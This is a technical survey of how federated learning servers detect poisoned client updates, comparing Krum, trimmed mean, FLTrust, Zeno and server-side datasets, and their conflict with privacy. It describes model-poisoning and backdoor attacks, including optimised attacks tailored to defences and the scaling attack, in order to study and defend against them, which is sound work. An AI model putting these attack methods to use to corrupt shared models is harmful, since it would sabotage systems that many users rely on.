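# Server-side datasets for detecting malicious updates in federated learning, and their conflict with privacy

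## Federated learning and the problem of poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and gave it its standard form in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. According to *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), Google has since used it to predict the next word on its Android keyboard, WeBank has used it to predict credit risk, and more than ten pharmaceutical companies have used it to look for drugs.

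In federated learning, the server merges model updates that participants compute on data it cannot see. Any participant can therefore send an update meant to damage the model, and the server has little information to distinguish it from an honest update based on unusual data. One family of defences, with FLTrust among the best known, gives the server a small dataset of its own to judge the updates against. This is in tension with the original reason for using federated learning, which was to keep user data away from the server.

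### One round of training

The participants are a server and a set of clients, where a client is a device or an organisation with its own data. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the model's parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers. It picks some of the clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to shift the parameters to lower the model's error on that batch, shifts them a little, and repeats, often for several passes over its data. It ends with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ and sends them back. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by the size of its dataset:

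$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples the participating clients hold between them. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Most later papers write the same step in terms of updates. A client's update is the difference $g_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and the server adds the weighted average of the updates to the current model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

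When each client trains for many steps between rounds, fewer rounds are needed. This saves communication, the scarce resource on phones, and gives an attacker fewer chances to interfere. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues needed 280 rounds of FedAvg to reach 80% accuracy, compared with 3,750 when each client took a single step per round.

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples look like a random draw from the common pool. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, because people write and photograph different things. To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues divided MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, among 100 clients so that most had only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still reached 99% accuracy, but in one configuration it took 229 rounds, compared with 20 on IID data.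 Honest updates from such clients point in quite different directions. This slows averaging, but it is a bigger problem for a rule that treats any deviating update as suspect, because the rule can flag honest updates.

### Two privacy claims, and who trusts whom

The first claim made for federated learning, that raw data stay with the client, holds by design because the client transmits only parameters. Plain FedAvg does not satisfy the second claim, that nobody, including the server, sees what any single client sent, because the server can read every update.

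The difference matters because a client's update can reveal its training data. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a simple text model that takes word counts as input, where the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Updates from larger networks are harder to interpret, but later work on gradient inversion has reconstructed training data from them too. Hiding individual updates requires additional methods, chiefly secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Differential privacy offers further protection by adding noise to limit what an output reveals about any one person. The 2016 paper left both methods to future work, noting that they suit FedAvg well. Secure aggregation conflicts with defences that inspect updates one by one, because these need more than the sum that FedAvg uses.

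McMahan and colleagues conceded that clients must still place some trust in the server. The literature on malicious clients usually goes further and assumes that the server is honest. Cao and colleagues rule out an attacker who compromises it, and González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) likewise describe a trusted central server in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing defences. These papers need a server that applies the chosen aggregation rule faithfully. That does not settle whether clients should let the server read their updates, since it could follow the rule and still use the updates to learn about their data.

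### How a client poisons the model

A malicious client may be a fake account the attacker created or a genuine device the attacker took over. It can send any update and can coordinate with others. Papers often call such clients "Byzantine", a word from distributed computing that also covers innocent faults. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) lists miscalibrated scanners and mismatched label codes among the causes of such faults in a hospital network.

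Averaging offers no protection at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that combines the updates linearly can tolerate even one malicious client. The algebra is short. Suppose client $a$ has weight $p_a$ in the average and wants the merged update to equal some vector $v$ of its choosing. It sends

$$g_a = \frac{1}{p_a}\Big(v - \sum_{i \neq a} p_i\, g_i\Big)$$

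and the weighted sum comes out at exactly $v$. Hitting $v$ precisely requires knowledge of everyone else's updates, but a big enough vector in a bad direction will swamp them without any such knowledge.

Attackers can produce a harmful update in two ways. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training examples, usually by flipping labels, and then trains as instructed. On MNIST, for example, every 0 becomes a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on. In update poisoning (the literature says "model poisoning"), the client writes the harmful update directly. This attack is stronger because the client can send any update that poisoned data would produce, as well as updates that no dataset would produce. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) formulates update poisoning as an optimisation problem. In each round the attacker estimates the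 merged update $g$ that the server would compute without interference, then searches for malicious updates that push the actual result $g'$ as far as possible in the opposite direction. It does this by maximising $s^{\top}(g - g')$, where $s$ holds the signs of the entries of $g$. Because $g'$ depends on the server's rule for merging updates, the attacker can tailor the attack to the defence. In the strongest version the attacker also knows every honest client's data and update. This is unrealistic in most deployments, but Fang and colleagues use it to estimate the upper limit of the threat.

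Attacks differ in aim as well. An untargeted attack raises the model's error on ordinary inputs until the model is useless. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs with a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In one common version, the scaling attack, malicious clients add trigger-stamped examples with a false label to their data, train on the mixture, and multiply the resulting update by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute it. When Cao and colleagues ran this attack against FedAvg on non-IID MNIST data, the model gave the false label to every input with the trigger. Its error on ordinary digits was 0.02, compared with 0.04 without any attack, so monitoring overall accuracy would have shown an improvement.

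### Rules that compare updates with one another

The first defences required no data on the server and replaced the average of the clients' updates with a statistic that outliers cannot shift far. Here $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious clients the defence is meant to withstand.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, sums the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest other updates, keeps the update with the smallest total, and discards the rest. The rationale is that an update close to many others can do limited harm even if it is malicious. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. Trimmed mean sorts each parameter's values, drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest, with $k$ at least $f$, and averages what remains.

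All of these need an honest majority. Once the attacker supplies half the values for a parameter, it can control the median, and trimmed mean has no values left if it must cut $f$ from each end. Krum can fail when $n \le 2f+1$, because all the neighbours counted in a malicious update's score can then come from the other $f-1$ malicious updates. If the attacker sends identical updates, the distances between them are zero, and Krum picks one. Krum's formal condition is slightly stricter, $n \ge 2f+3$.

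No cleverer rule of this type escapes the limit. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule by the worst-case squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates, divided by the spread of those honest updates. They call this ratio $\kappa^\star$. For any rule it is finite only if $n > 2f$, and even then it is at least

$$\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

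With 100 clients, that floor is 0.33 when 20 are malicious, 2 when 40 are, and 24.5 when 49 are. Because of the division by the honest spread, an attacker may also be able to move the result further from the honest clients' average, for a given $\kappa^\star$, when those clients' data differ more. Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This variant averages several of the best-scoring updates, and practitioners already preferred it to Krum. For 20 malicious clients in 100, their upper bounds on $\kappa^\star$ are about 7.8 for Krum and 4.4 for MultiKrum.

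Guarantees of another kind concern the error of the finished model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that with trimmed mean the error shrinks in the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{sn}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the malicious fraction and $s$ the number of examples per client. Recruiting more clients reduces only the second term. The attacker's share, the first term, falls only if each client has more data. Fang and colleagues objected that such rates ignore constants, so that a model can satisfy the guarantee and still perform badly. Their attacks were meant to show as much, and on MNIST they raised the error of a network trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75.

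### The 2021 result and how researchers test these rules now

Cao and colleagues, who presented FLTrust at a security conference in February 2021, reported a starker result. They split MNIST IID across 100 clients, made 20 of them malicious, and told Krum the true number of attackers, which a real server would not know. An attack tuned to Krum raised its test error from 0.10 to 0.90, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The same attack raised undefended FedAvg's error only from 0.04 to 0.10. Krum uses a single client's update each round, so an attacker whose update is selected controls the entire global update. Trimmed mean and median did better on IID data, where an attack tuned to them raised their error from 0.06 to 0.13, but on a non-IID split the same attack raised it to 0.23 and 0.43, respectively. The paper attributed these failures to the server's lack of a "root of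 trust", since it can compare a client's update only with those of other clients, any of which might be malicious.

That experiment is still sound evidence of what a tailored attack can do to Krum, but it is now a weaker guide to how such rules perform in general. Each client took one training step per round for 2,000 rounds, and *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a survey of 50 defences with its own re-tests, found that such slow training makes attacks look more effective. With trimmed mean on MNIST, an attack that cut accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 slow rounds cut it only from 98% to 96% when FedAvg finished in 50 rounds. The survey's other criticisms suggest that many published defences also look better than they are. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, which is easy to defend, about half used IID data, and about 40% tested only crude attacks. With 20% malicious clients, trimmed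 mean lost less than 1% of accuracy on MNIST but up to 50% on CIFAR-10.

The 20% figure is questionable for phones. A re-test used a dataset with about 340,000 users, where reaching 20% would mean hijacking more than 60,000 devices. In that test, the attack had no effect when under 2% of clients were malicious, even if the server simply averaged the updates.

Testing has since become more demanding. González and colleagues run a suite of attacks at each combination of attacker numbers and data heterogeneity, including attacks whose strength is tuned to do the most damage, and report the accuracy under the worst one. They do this because an aggregation rule can withstand one attack but fail against another, as trimmed mean does in their example. They also warn that with strongly non-IID data these rules discard honest updates as outliers. One partial remedy is to mix each update with its nearest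 neighbours before applying the rule.

In an experiment in *PoCQ* (2026) with four malicious clients among 20 and non-IID data, Krum averaged 45.97% accuracy. *PoCQ* attributes this more to Krum itself than to the attacks, because no single client held representative data. Undefended averaging performed best against two attacks that keep malicious updates within the normal spread.

Malkani used real hospital data, where a federation may have only four or six members. Krum needs at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so it cannot protect a federation of four. In a six-centre skin-lesion dataset, one centre holds 53.4% of the images, so a median weighted by data returns that centre's update even if it is malicious and all the others are honest. Malkani also re-ran the training without the attacking hospital to see how much of the drop in performance came from losing its honest data.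 When the dominant centre attacked, rules that counted hospitals equally lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points from the missing data and only 2.3 to 3.8 from the attack itself. Rules weighted by data lost 16.1 to 25.1 points to the attack. Even without an attack, the equal-count rules discounted the hospital whose updates were most unusual, which in a heart-disease dataset was the smallest one, in Switzerland.

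Much of this trouble comes from judging clients' updates only against each other. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that a server can also check updates against its own clean dataset. The paper lists this strategy, along with Krum and the median, among the methods for clients with similar data.

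## What a server-side dataset is and why it helps against a majority of attackers

A server with its own dataset can check whether an update improves the model on that dataset, or how closely the update resembles one computed from it. Any dataset used this way is called an auxiliary dataset. More specific names refer partly to where the data come from and partly to what the server computes with them.

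A validation set is a batch of examples on which the server measures the model's error before and after applying an update. In FLTrust, Cao and colleagues use the term "root dataset" for a small training set that the service provider collects by hand and trusts to be clean. The server trains on it as a client would to produce the server update. Fewer than 100 examples were enough in their experiments. Public or proxy data come from another source. For example, a published collection of handwriting can stand in for the handwriting of a bank's customers. Generated data come from a generative model. The names overlap, since a provider could check a public collection by hand and then use it as a root dataset.

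The server can use its data to judge updates, to train the model, or both. In *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), the server uses its sample only to score clients' updates, then averages the best-scoring ones. FLTrust also averages only clients' updates, although it rescales them to the length of the server update. *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Cao and Lai, 2019) does both, adding the server's own gradient to the average. (This is Xinyang Cao, not Xiaoyu Cao, the first author of FLTrust.) If the server in this method rejects every client, it continues training on its own data, whereas Zeno needs at least one honest client. When a method does both, part of its advantage over a rival may come from the extra training data.

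### What the data must be like

All these methods assume clean data, meaning that no attacker planted or mislabelled any of the examples. They also need labels if the loss function uses them. For digit recognition, someone has to label each image with its digit, while for next-word prediction the label is the next word in the text.

The data must also be representative, but the methods differ in how strictly. Cao and Lai assume that the server's and the clients' examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *ByGARS* (2020), which turns the server's comparisons into a reputation score for each client, also relies on a shared distribution, which makes gradients from two small batches likely to point in similar directions. Xie and colleagues require the average loss on the server's sample to equal the loss over all clients' data. FLTrust has the loosest requirement, which is that the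 root dataset must not diverge too much from the overall training data.

Some of these assumptions come from settings where they are easy to meet. Cao and Lai describe a server that divides its own dataset among worker machines, so it can keep a few clean examples. When Xie and colleagues extend their guarantee to clients with different data, they assume the server holds the entire training set, as a coordinator of volunteer computers might. A server in federated learning has no such store of user data.

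Finally, some methods need data that attackers cannot predict. Zeno's server draws a fresh sample after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot fit their updates to the particular examples, even if they know the distribution. Cao and Lai instead choose a sample at the start and keep it. Public data is easier to predict because attackers can download it, but the server can still keep secret which examples it draws.

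### Why no rule can survive a malicious half

Suppose that 50 of 100 clients train on digits with the ordinary labels and the other 50 on digits with reversed labels, where a 0 is labelled 9. All of them follow the training procedure exactly. If the users intend the ordinary labels, the second group is malicious. If they intend the reversed labels, the first group is. The server receives the same 100 updates in both cases, so any rule that uses only the updates returns the same model, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

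To put this in numbers, let the honest updates average $\mu_1$ in the first case and $\mu_2$ in the second. The rule returns some vector $v$, and by the triangle inequality

$$\|v-\mu_1\| + \|v-\mu_2\| \ge \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|$$

The error is therefore at least half the distance between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in one of the two cases, and the attacker can make that distance as large as it likes. Randomising the rule does not help, because its output still has the same distribution in both cases, so in at least one of them the error is at least half that distance with probability at least one half.

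Attackers with a larger majority can split into multiple groups, each the size of the honest group. If the honest fraction is $\alpha$, there can be about $1/\alpha$ groups in total, only one of which is honest. With 10% honest clients, the server would have to pick the honest group out of ten.

Methods without server data can at best approach this limit. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) averages the gradients within groups of clients and then takes the geometric median of the group averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. The method tolerates $f$ malicious clients among $n$ as long as $2(1+\epsilon)f \le n$, for any fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

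When honest clients' data differ, even a minority of malicious clients can prevent an algorithm from minimising the honest clients' average loss. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) describes a proof by Su and Vaidya that no algorithm can do this in general. An algorithm can minimise a weighted average of the honest clients' losses, but with $h$ honest and $f$ malicious clients, it can guarantee a meaningful weight to at most $h-f$ of the honest ones. With 80 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, the data of up to 20 honest clients may have almost no influence. Minimising the unweighted average exactly requires further conditions, such as redundancy between the clients' loss functions.

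### How a few trusted examples break the tie

In the digit example, the provider could tell which group to trust by using a few images whose labels it has checked. A model trained on the first group's updates classifies these images correctly, while one trained on the second group's updates gets them wrong.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this idea into a general theory. In its semi-verified model, the learner sees $n$ data points, of which an unknown fraction $\alpha$ come from the distribution of interest and the rest are arbitrary. It also sees $k$ verified points that certainly come from that distribution. The learner can work in two stages. It first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right, and then uses the verified points to choose among them. The first stage on its own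 is called list-decodable learning. It works because bad points that resemble the good ones can shift the answer only slightly, while bad points that would shift it more look different and form a separate cluster.

For estimating a mean, the list has on the order of $1/\alpha$ candidates. If the good points have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the error of the best candidate is of order

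$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}$$

Choosing among $m$ candidates then takes only about $\log m$ verified points. A simple case shows why so few are enough. Suppose two candidates lie a distance $D$ apart and the verified points are Gaussian around one of them. Only their position along the line between the candidates matters. Along that line the average of $k$ points has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so the learner picks the wrong candidate with probability at most

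$$e^{-kD^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

The chance of a mistake does not depend on the number of parameters, $d$. With $D = 4\sigma$ and five points, it is below one in 20,000. Estimating the mean from the same five points alone would give an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$, which is roughly $450\sigma$ for a million parameters. This is why a sample far too small to train a model can still be large enough to judge updates.

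The theory has two limits that matter for federated learning. It needs at least $d/\alpha$ untrusted points, and each client's update counts as one point, so a model with a million parameters and 10% honest clients would need ten million updates per round. The guarantee is also uninformative for some tasks. For a standard linear classifier with logistic loss, Charikar and colleagues obtain an error bound of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, but a model that ignores its input already achieves a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

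Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, removed a different limit. With earlier methods, even the best candidate on the list kept an error that no amount of data could reduce. For Gaussian data with $\sigma = 1$, they reach any chosen error $\varepsilon$ by allowing a longer list, whose length $L$ satisfies, for some constant $C$,

$$\ln L \le C\left(\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

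The number of trusted points needed is of order $\log L/\varepsilon^2$, again independent of $d$. But with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 19,000 times $C$, and the number of untrusted points must exceed $e^L$, so the result shows what is possible in principle but is not a usable defence. Chen and colleagues also note that the best way to combine trusted and untrusted data was still an open question in 2025.

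### The alternative of training on the server's sample alone

A server with clean, representative data can make itself immune to malicious clients simply by ignoring all clients and training on its own sample. Any defence that uses such a sample has to do better than this, or including the clients adds risk without benefit. The same standard applies to FLTrust's convergence theorem and its comparison with server-only training.

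Cao and Lai's method makes the comparison easy to follow. At the start the server sets aside a clean sample of $N_A$ examples. In each round it computes a gradient $g_0$ on them and accepts client $j$'s gradient $g_j$ only if

$$\|g_j - g_0\| \le \xi\,\|g_0\|$$

where $\xi$ is a constant that sets how much deviation to allow. It then averages the accepted gradients together with $g_0$, weighting each by the number of examples behind it. A small $\xi$ keeps out more attackers but also more honest clients.

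Whatever the attackers send, every accepted gradient lies within $\xi\|g_0\|$ of the server's, and so does the average. If $\nabla F$ is the true gradient over the whole population and $G$ is the average the server uses, it follows that

$$\|G-\nabla F\| \le (1+\xi)\,\|g_0-\nabla F\| + \xi\,\|\nabla F\|$$

The first term on the right is the sampling error of the server's own gradient, which is of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ up to logarithmic factors. The second term shrinks as training approaches the optimum. Cao and Lai prove that, for any number of malicious clients, the parameters converge quickly to within a distance of order $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ of the optimum. Halving this distance takes four times as many server examples or a quarter as many parameters. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which rules out neural networks.

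By this measure, the method fails the test. Cao and Lai acknowledge that their bound is no tighter than the one for training on the server's sample alone. The bound allows any number of attackers, so in the worst case every client is malicious and the gradients that pass the check can only add error.

Cao and Lai obtain a better bound when the server knows an upper limit $f$ on the number of malicious clients, which may exceed half. The server then keeps only the $n-f$ accepted gradients closest to its own gradient, $g_0$. However, the proof assumes that an accepted malicious gradient is no further from the true gradient than the worst honest one. Attackers who knew the server's sample could violate this assumption by sending back $g_0$ itself. It would pass any distance check, but it has the full sampling error of the server's sample, which Cao and Lai assume is no larger than any client's.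 The better bound therefore depends on keeping the server's sample secret, unlike the weaker one.

The experiments are more favourable than the theory. In a simulated regression with 20 parameters, 100 clients and 1,000 server examples, the method beat server-only training even when 90 clients were malicious, so it gained something from the ten honest ones. With 60 malicious clients that reversed their gradients, it reached a target loss in 140 rounds, compared with 300 for the server alone. With 30 of 50 clients malicious and 200 images on the server, it also beat server-only training at telling handwritten 3s from 5s and cars from planes. But the attackers only reversed their gradients or sent random ones, and none tried to stay just inside the acceptance radius, which is the risk identified in the theory.

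### Using the sample only where it is needed

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is a serious problem for modern models. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, give *ByGARS* and Zeno the same $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ rate as Cao and Lai's method. Zhao and Wan's alternative relies on the server's sample in a few directions and on the clients in all the others.

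They first show why the sample must stay secret. Suppose the attackers control half the clients and know the average gradient $\mu_A$ on the server's sample. For each gradient $x$ that their clients would honestly have sent, the attackers can instead send its mirror image, $2\mu_A - x$. The server then receives two groups of gradients that are symmetric around $\mu_A$, and it cannot tell from its sample which group is honest. Against attackers with this knowledge, no method can do better overall than using the sample alone.

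If the sample is secret, the server proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the directions in which the clients' gradients vary most.
2. If the variance in the $p$-th most variable direction exceeds a threshold $\lambda_c$, it removes gradients at random, with a higher chance for those that lie far out in the top $p$ directions, and measures the variances again.
3. Once that variance is below the threshold, it averages the remaining gradients to get $\mu_S$.
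4. It takes the top $p$ directions of the answer from its own sample and all the others from the clients.

With $P$ as the projection onto those $p$ directions, the result is

$$\hat\mu = P\mu_A + (I-P)\mu_S$$

The reasoning is that attackers cannot move the clients' average far in a direction without creating a large spread there. They can also do this in only a limited number of directions, because $1/\alpha$ groups differ from one another in fewer than $1/\alpha$ directions. The proof accordingly requires $p$ to be greater than $8/\alpha$, however many parameters the model has. Apart from a negligible term, the expected squared error is at most

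$$\frac{3\sigma^2 p}{N_A} + \frac{15\lambda_c}{2\alpha}$$

The server's sample contributes only the first term, in which $3p$ replaces $d$. With 30% honest clients and 50 server examples, $p$ can be 27 and the first term is about $1.6\sigma^2$. Training a 25,000-parameter model on the same 50 examples alone would give a squared error of up to $500\sigma^2$ in each gradient.

The second term depends on how the attackers choose their clients. If they take over clients at random, the remaining honest clients still represent the population. If they inspect everyone's data before choosing, the remaining honest clients may be a skewed group, and $\lambda_c$ has to be larger by a factor of roughly $1/\alpha$. The table shows how the trained model's final error scales in each case, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, where $s$ is the number of examples per client.

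| Method | Final error | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Server's sample alone | $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ | Clean, representative sample |
| Cao and Lai, no limit on attackers | $\sqrt{d/N_A}$ | Clean, representative sample |
| Zhao and Wan, clients taken over at random | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\right)$ | Sample also secret; at least about $d/\alpha$ clients |
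| Zhao and Wan, clients chosen after inspection | $\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_A}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha s}}\right)$ | Sample also secret; at least about $d/\alpha$ clients |

Under these conditions the method passes the test in theory, since its error no longer grows with $d$. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the same paper, also claim that combining the two sources works significantly better than using either one alone. But the condition on the number of clients is very restrictive. Zhao and Wan's MNIST experiment used a small network with about 25,000 parameters and 500 clients, 150 of them honest, while the condition requires roughly 85,000 clients. With the experiment's numbers, the second term of the bound alone is about $2{,}300\sigma^2$, more than four times the error bound for the server's sample by itself. Zhao and Wan acknowledge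 that they have no satisfactory bound when parameters far outnumber clients. Their proof that no method can achieve a better rate is also limited, since it covers only about five server examples for a model of this size.

Zhao and Wan's method did better in experiments than its guarantee. In simulated regressions with 350 of 500 clients malicious and 50 server examples, it matched the older methods at 25 parameters and still worked at 100 and above, where the older methods no longer converged to a reasonable answer. On MNIST, again with 70% of clients malicious, Cao and Lai's distance check made no useful progress in the first ten rounds and stayed uncompetitive, even though the server was given the number of attackers. Zeno did much better, which Zhao and Wan attribute to the fact that it favors gradients pointing the same way as the server's. Their own method did best, though by a smaller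 margin when only 30% of clients were malicious.

The malicious clients in those regressions sent random noise, which is much easier to recognise than updates from a group that trains consistently on a false version of the task. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno against an attack closer to the second kind, in which clients reversed every label in their data.

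## Scoring updates by testing them on the server's data

The most direct way to use an auxiliary dataset is to apply each update and test the resulting model on the server's examples. The server can measure the error rate, which is the share of examples the model gets wrong, or the loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in each answer. Fang and colleagues built defences on both measures and tested them against their own attacks. Zeno uses only the loss and, unlike those defences, has a convergence theorem.

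### Leaving out one client at a time

Fang and colleagues started from older defences that clean a training set by removing the examples that hurt the model, and applied the same idea to clients' updates. Their server has a validation set, an aggregation rule such as Krum, and an upper limit $c$ on the number of malicious clients. In each round it does the following:

1. It applies the aggregation rule to all the updates, which gives model $A$.
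2. For each client, it applies the rule again without that client's update, which gives model $B$.
3. It measures both models on the validation set and subtracts $B$'s result from $A$'s. A large positive difference means that the client's update made the model worse.
4. It drops the $c$ updates with the largest differences and applies the rule to the rest.

Error-rate-based rejection compares error rates in step 3, and loss-based rejection compares losses. A combined version drops every update that either test would drop.

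The experiment used a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) on MNIST, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation images. The attackers saw only their own clients' data and tailored their updates to either Krum or trimmed mean. Without an attack, the test error was 0.14 for Krum, 0.12 for trimmed mean and 0.13 for the median, with or without the filters. The table shows the test error under attack.

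| Server's rule | Attack tailored to | No filter | Error-rate-based | Loss-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

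Loss-based rejection fully removed the effect of the attack tailored to trimmed mean when the server used trimmed mean or the median. But it left Krum with an error of 0.58, about four times the error without an attack. In three of the six rows, it gave a slightly higher error than using no filter. Error-rate-based rejection increased the median's error under both attacks. Fang and colleagues attribute these increases to the filters removing honest updates. They also warn that the filters slow the model's adaptation to new kinds of data, because clients who hold such data can look malicious.

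The failure with Krum probably comes from the leave-one-out comparison. Krum outputs a single client's update, and the attack adds 19 near-copies of the update that Krum is meant to choose. If the server leaves out the chosen update, Krum can pick one of the copies, and if it leaves out any other update, Krum will usually make the same choice as before. Models $A$ and $B$ are then almost identical for every client, so the differences between them do little to identify the malicious ones.

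The error rate also gives many clients the same score. On 100 images it can change only in steps of 0.01, and one client's update among 100 will often not change any of the model's answers. The loss is continuous, so it can separate these clients.

### How Zeno scores an update

Zeno avoids the problem of near-copies by applying each update alone to the current model and testing the result. A client's score does not depend on what the others sent, so malicious clients cannot improve one another's scores.

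In the notation of Xie and colleagues, $x$ is the current model, and there are $m$ clients, of which $q$ are faulty, meaning either malicious or broken. Each client sends a gradient $u$, which points in the direction of increasing loss, so the server would move the model to $x - \gamma u$, where the learning rate $\gamma$ sets the step size. (In the terms used so far, the client's update is $-\gamma u$.) The server draws a few test examples, computes the average loss $f$ on them before and after the step, and gives the gradient the score

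$$\text{Score}(u) = f(x) - f(x-\gamma u) - \rho\,\|u\|^2$$

The first two terms measure how much the step lowers the loss. The last term penalises large gradients, weighted by a small constant $\rho$. This penalty limits the damage from the server's mistakes, because a small harmful gradient has little effect and honest gradients can easily cancel it. The server ranks the gradients by score, drops the $b$ lowest, and averages the other $m-b$. It has to choose $b$ in advance, and $b$ must be at least $q$.

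A model with one parameter shows how this works. Let the loss be $f(x) = x^2/2$, so the best model is $x = 0$, and let the current model be $x = 2$, where the true gradient is 2. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.0005$, four clients send these gradients:

| Gradient sent | Model after the step | Loss after the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 1.8 | 1.62 | 0.378 |
| −0.1 | 2.01 | 2.02 | −0.020 |
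| −2 | 2.2 | 2.42 | −0.422 |
| 100 | −8 | 32 | −35 |

The loss before the step is 2. With $b = 3$, the server keeps only the honest gradient, and the loss falls to 1.62. With $b = 2$, it also keeps the mildly harmful gradient of −0.1, and the average of the two lowers the loss only to 1.81. With $b = 1$, it also keeps the gradient of −2, and the loss rises slightly. The gradient of 100 has the same sign as the honest one and comes last only because it is so large that the step overshoots the minimum and lands at −8. This gradient loses 35 points, 30 from the loss test and 5 from the size penalty.

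The example also shows that Zeno uses its scores only to rank gradients. The gradient of −0.1 has a negative score, so it fails the server's test, but the server still averages it in if $b$ is too small. A larger $b$ would exclude it, but would also discard honest gradients whenever fewer than $b$ clients are faulty.

### Why the test examples come last

Zeno's convergence theorem depends on the server drawing a fresh sample each round after the gradients arrive. Let $F$ be the average loss over the whole population. The test loss $f$, computed on the sample, satisfies $\mathbb{E}[f(x-\gamma u)] = F(x-\gamma u)$ only if $u$ does not depend on the sampled examples. Attackers who knew which four images the server would use could break this condition by sending a gradient that lowered the loss on those four and raised it everywhere else.

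The analysis treats each round's examples as new draws from that population. A server that uses four examples per round would run out of 100 hand-labelled images after 25 rounds and then have to reuse them. Clients never see the images, but over a long training run the server would repeatedly choose gradients that suit the same 100 examples.

### What Zeno's theorem says, and a gap in it

The theorem bounds how the true loss changes in one round. It makes the following assumptions:

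- The test loss equals the true loss on average.
- The slope of the loss changes at a limited rate. Its curvature is at most $L$ and at least $\mu$, where $\mu$ may be negative, so the loss need not be bowl-shaped.
- The honest gradients equal the true gradient on average, with variance at most $V$ and mean squared length at most $G$. Faulty gradients can be anything.
- The learning rate is at most $1/L$, and $\rho = \beta\gamma^2/2$ for some $\beta$ greater than both 0 and $-\mu$.

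Let $\bar v$ be the average of the gradients the server keeps, and let $\Delta = \mathbb{E}[F(x-\gamma\bar v)] - F(x)$ be the expected change in the true loss. Xie and colleagues then state that

$$\Delta \le -\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla F(x)\|^2 + \gamma R V + \frac{\gamma^2 (L+\beta) G}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}$$

The first term on the right is the progress made by following the true gradient, and the other two are losses from noise. Unlike the guarantees for Krum and the median, the bound holds for any $q$ below $m$, so it requires only one honest client.

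If the server ranks the honest gradients by score and then adds the faulty ones, the score in each position can only stay the same or rise. The $m-b$ gradients that the server keeps therefore score at least as well, position by position, as the best $m-b$ honest ones. This comparison requires $b$ to be at least $q$, since otherwise there would be fewer than $m-b$ honest gradients. When the loss is not bowl-shaped, two steps can each lower it while their average raises it. The penalty compensates for this if $\rho$ is large enough.

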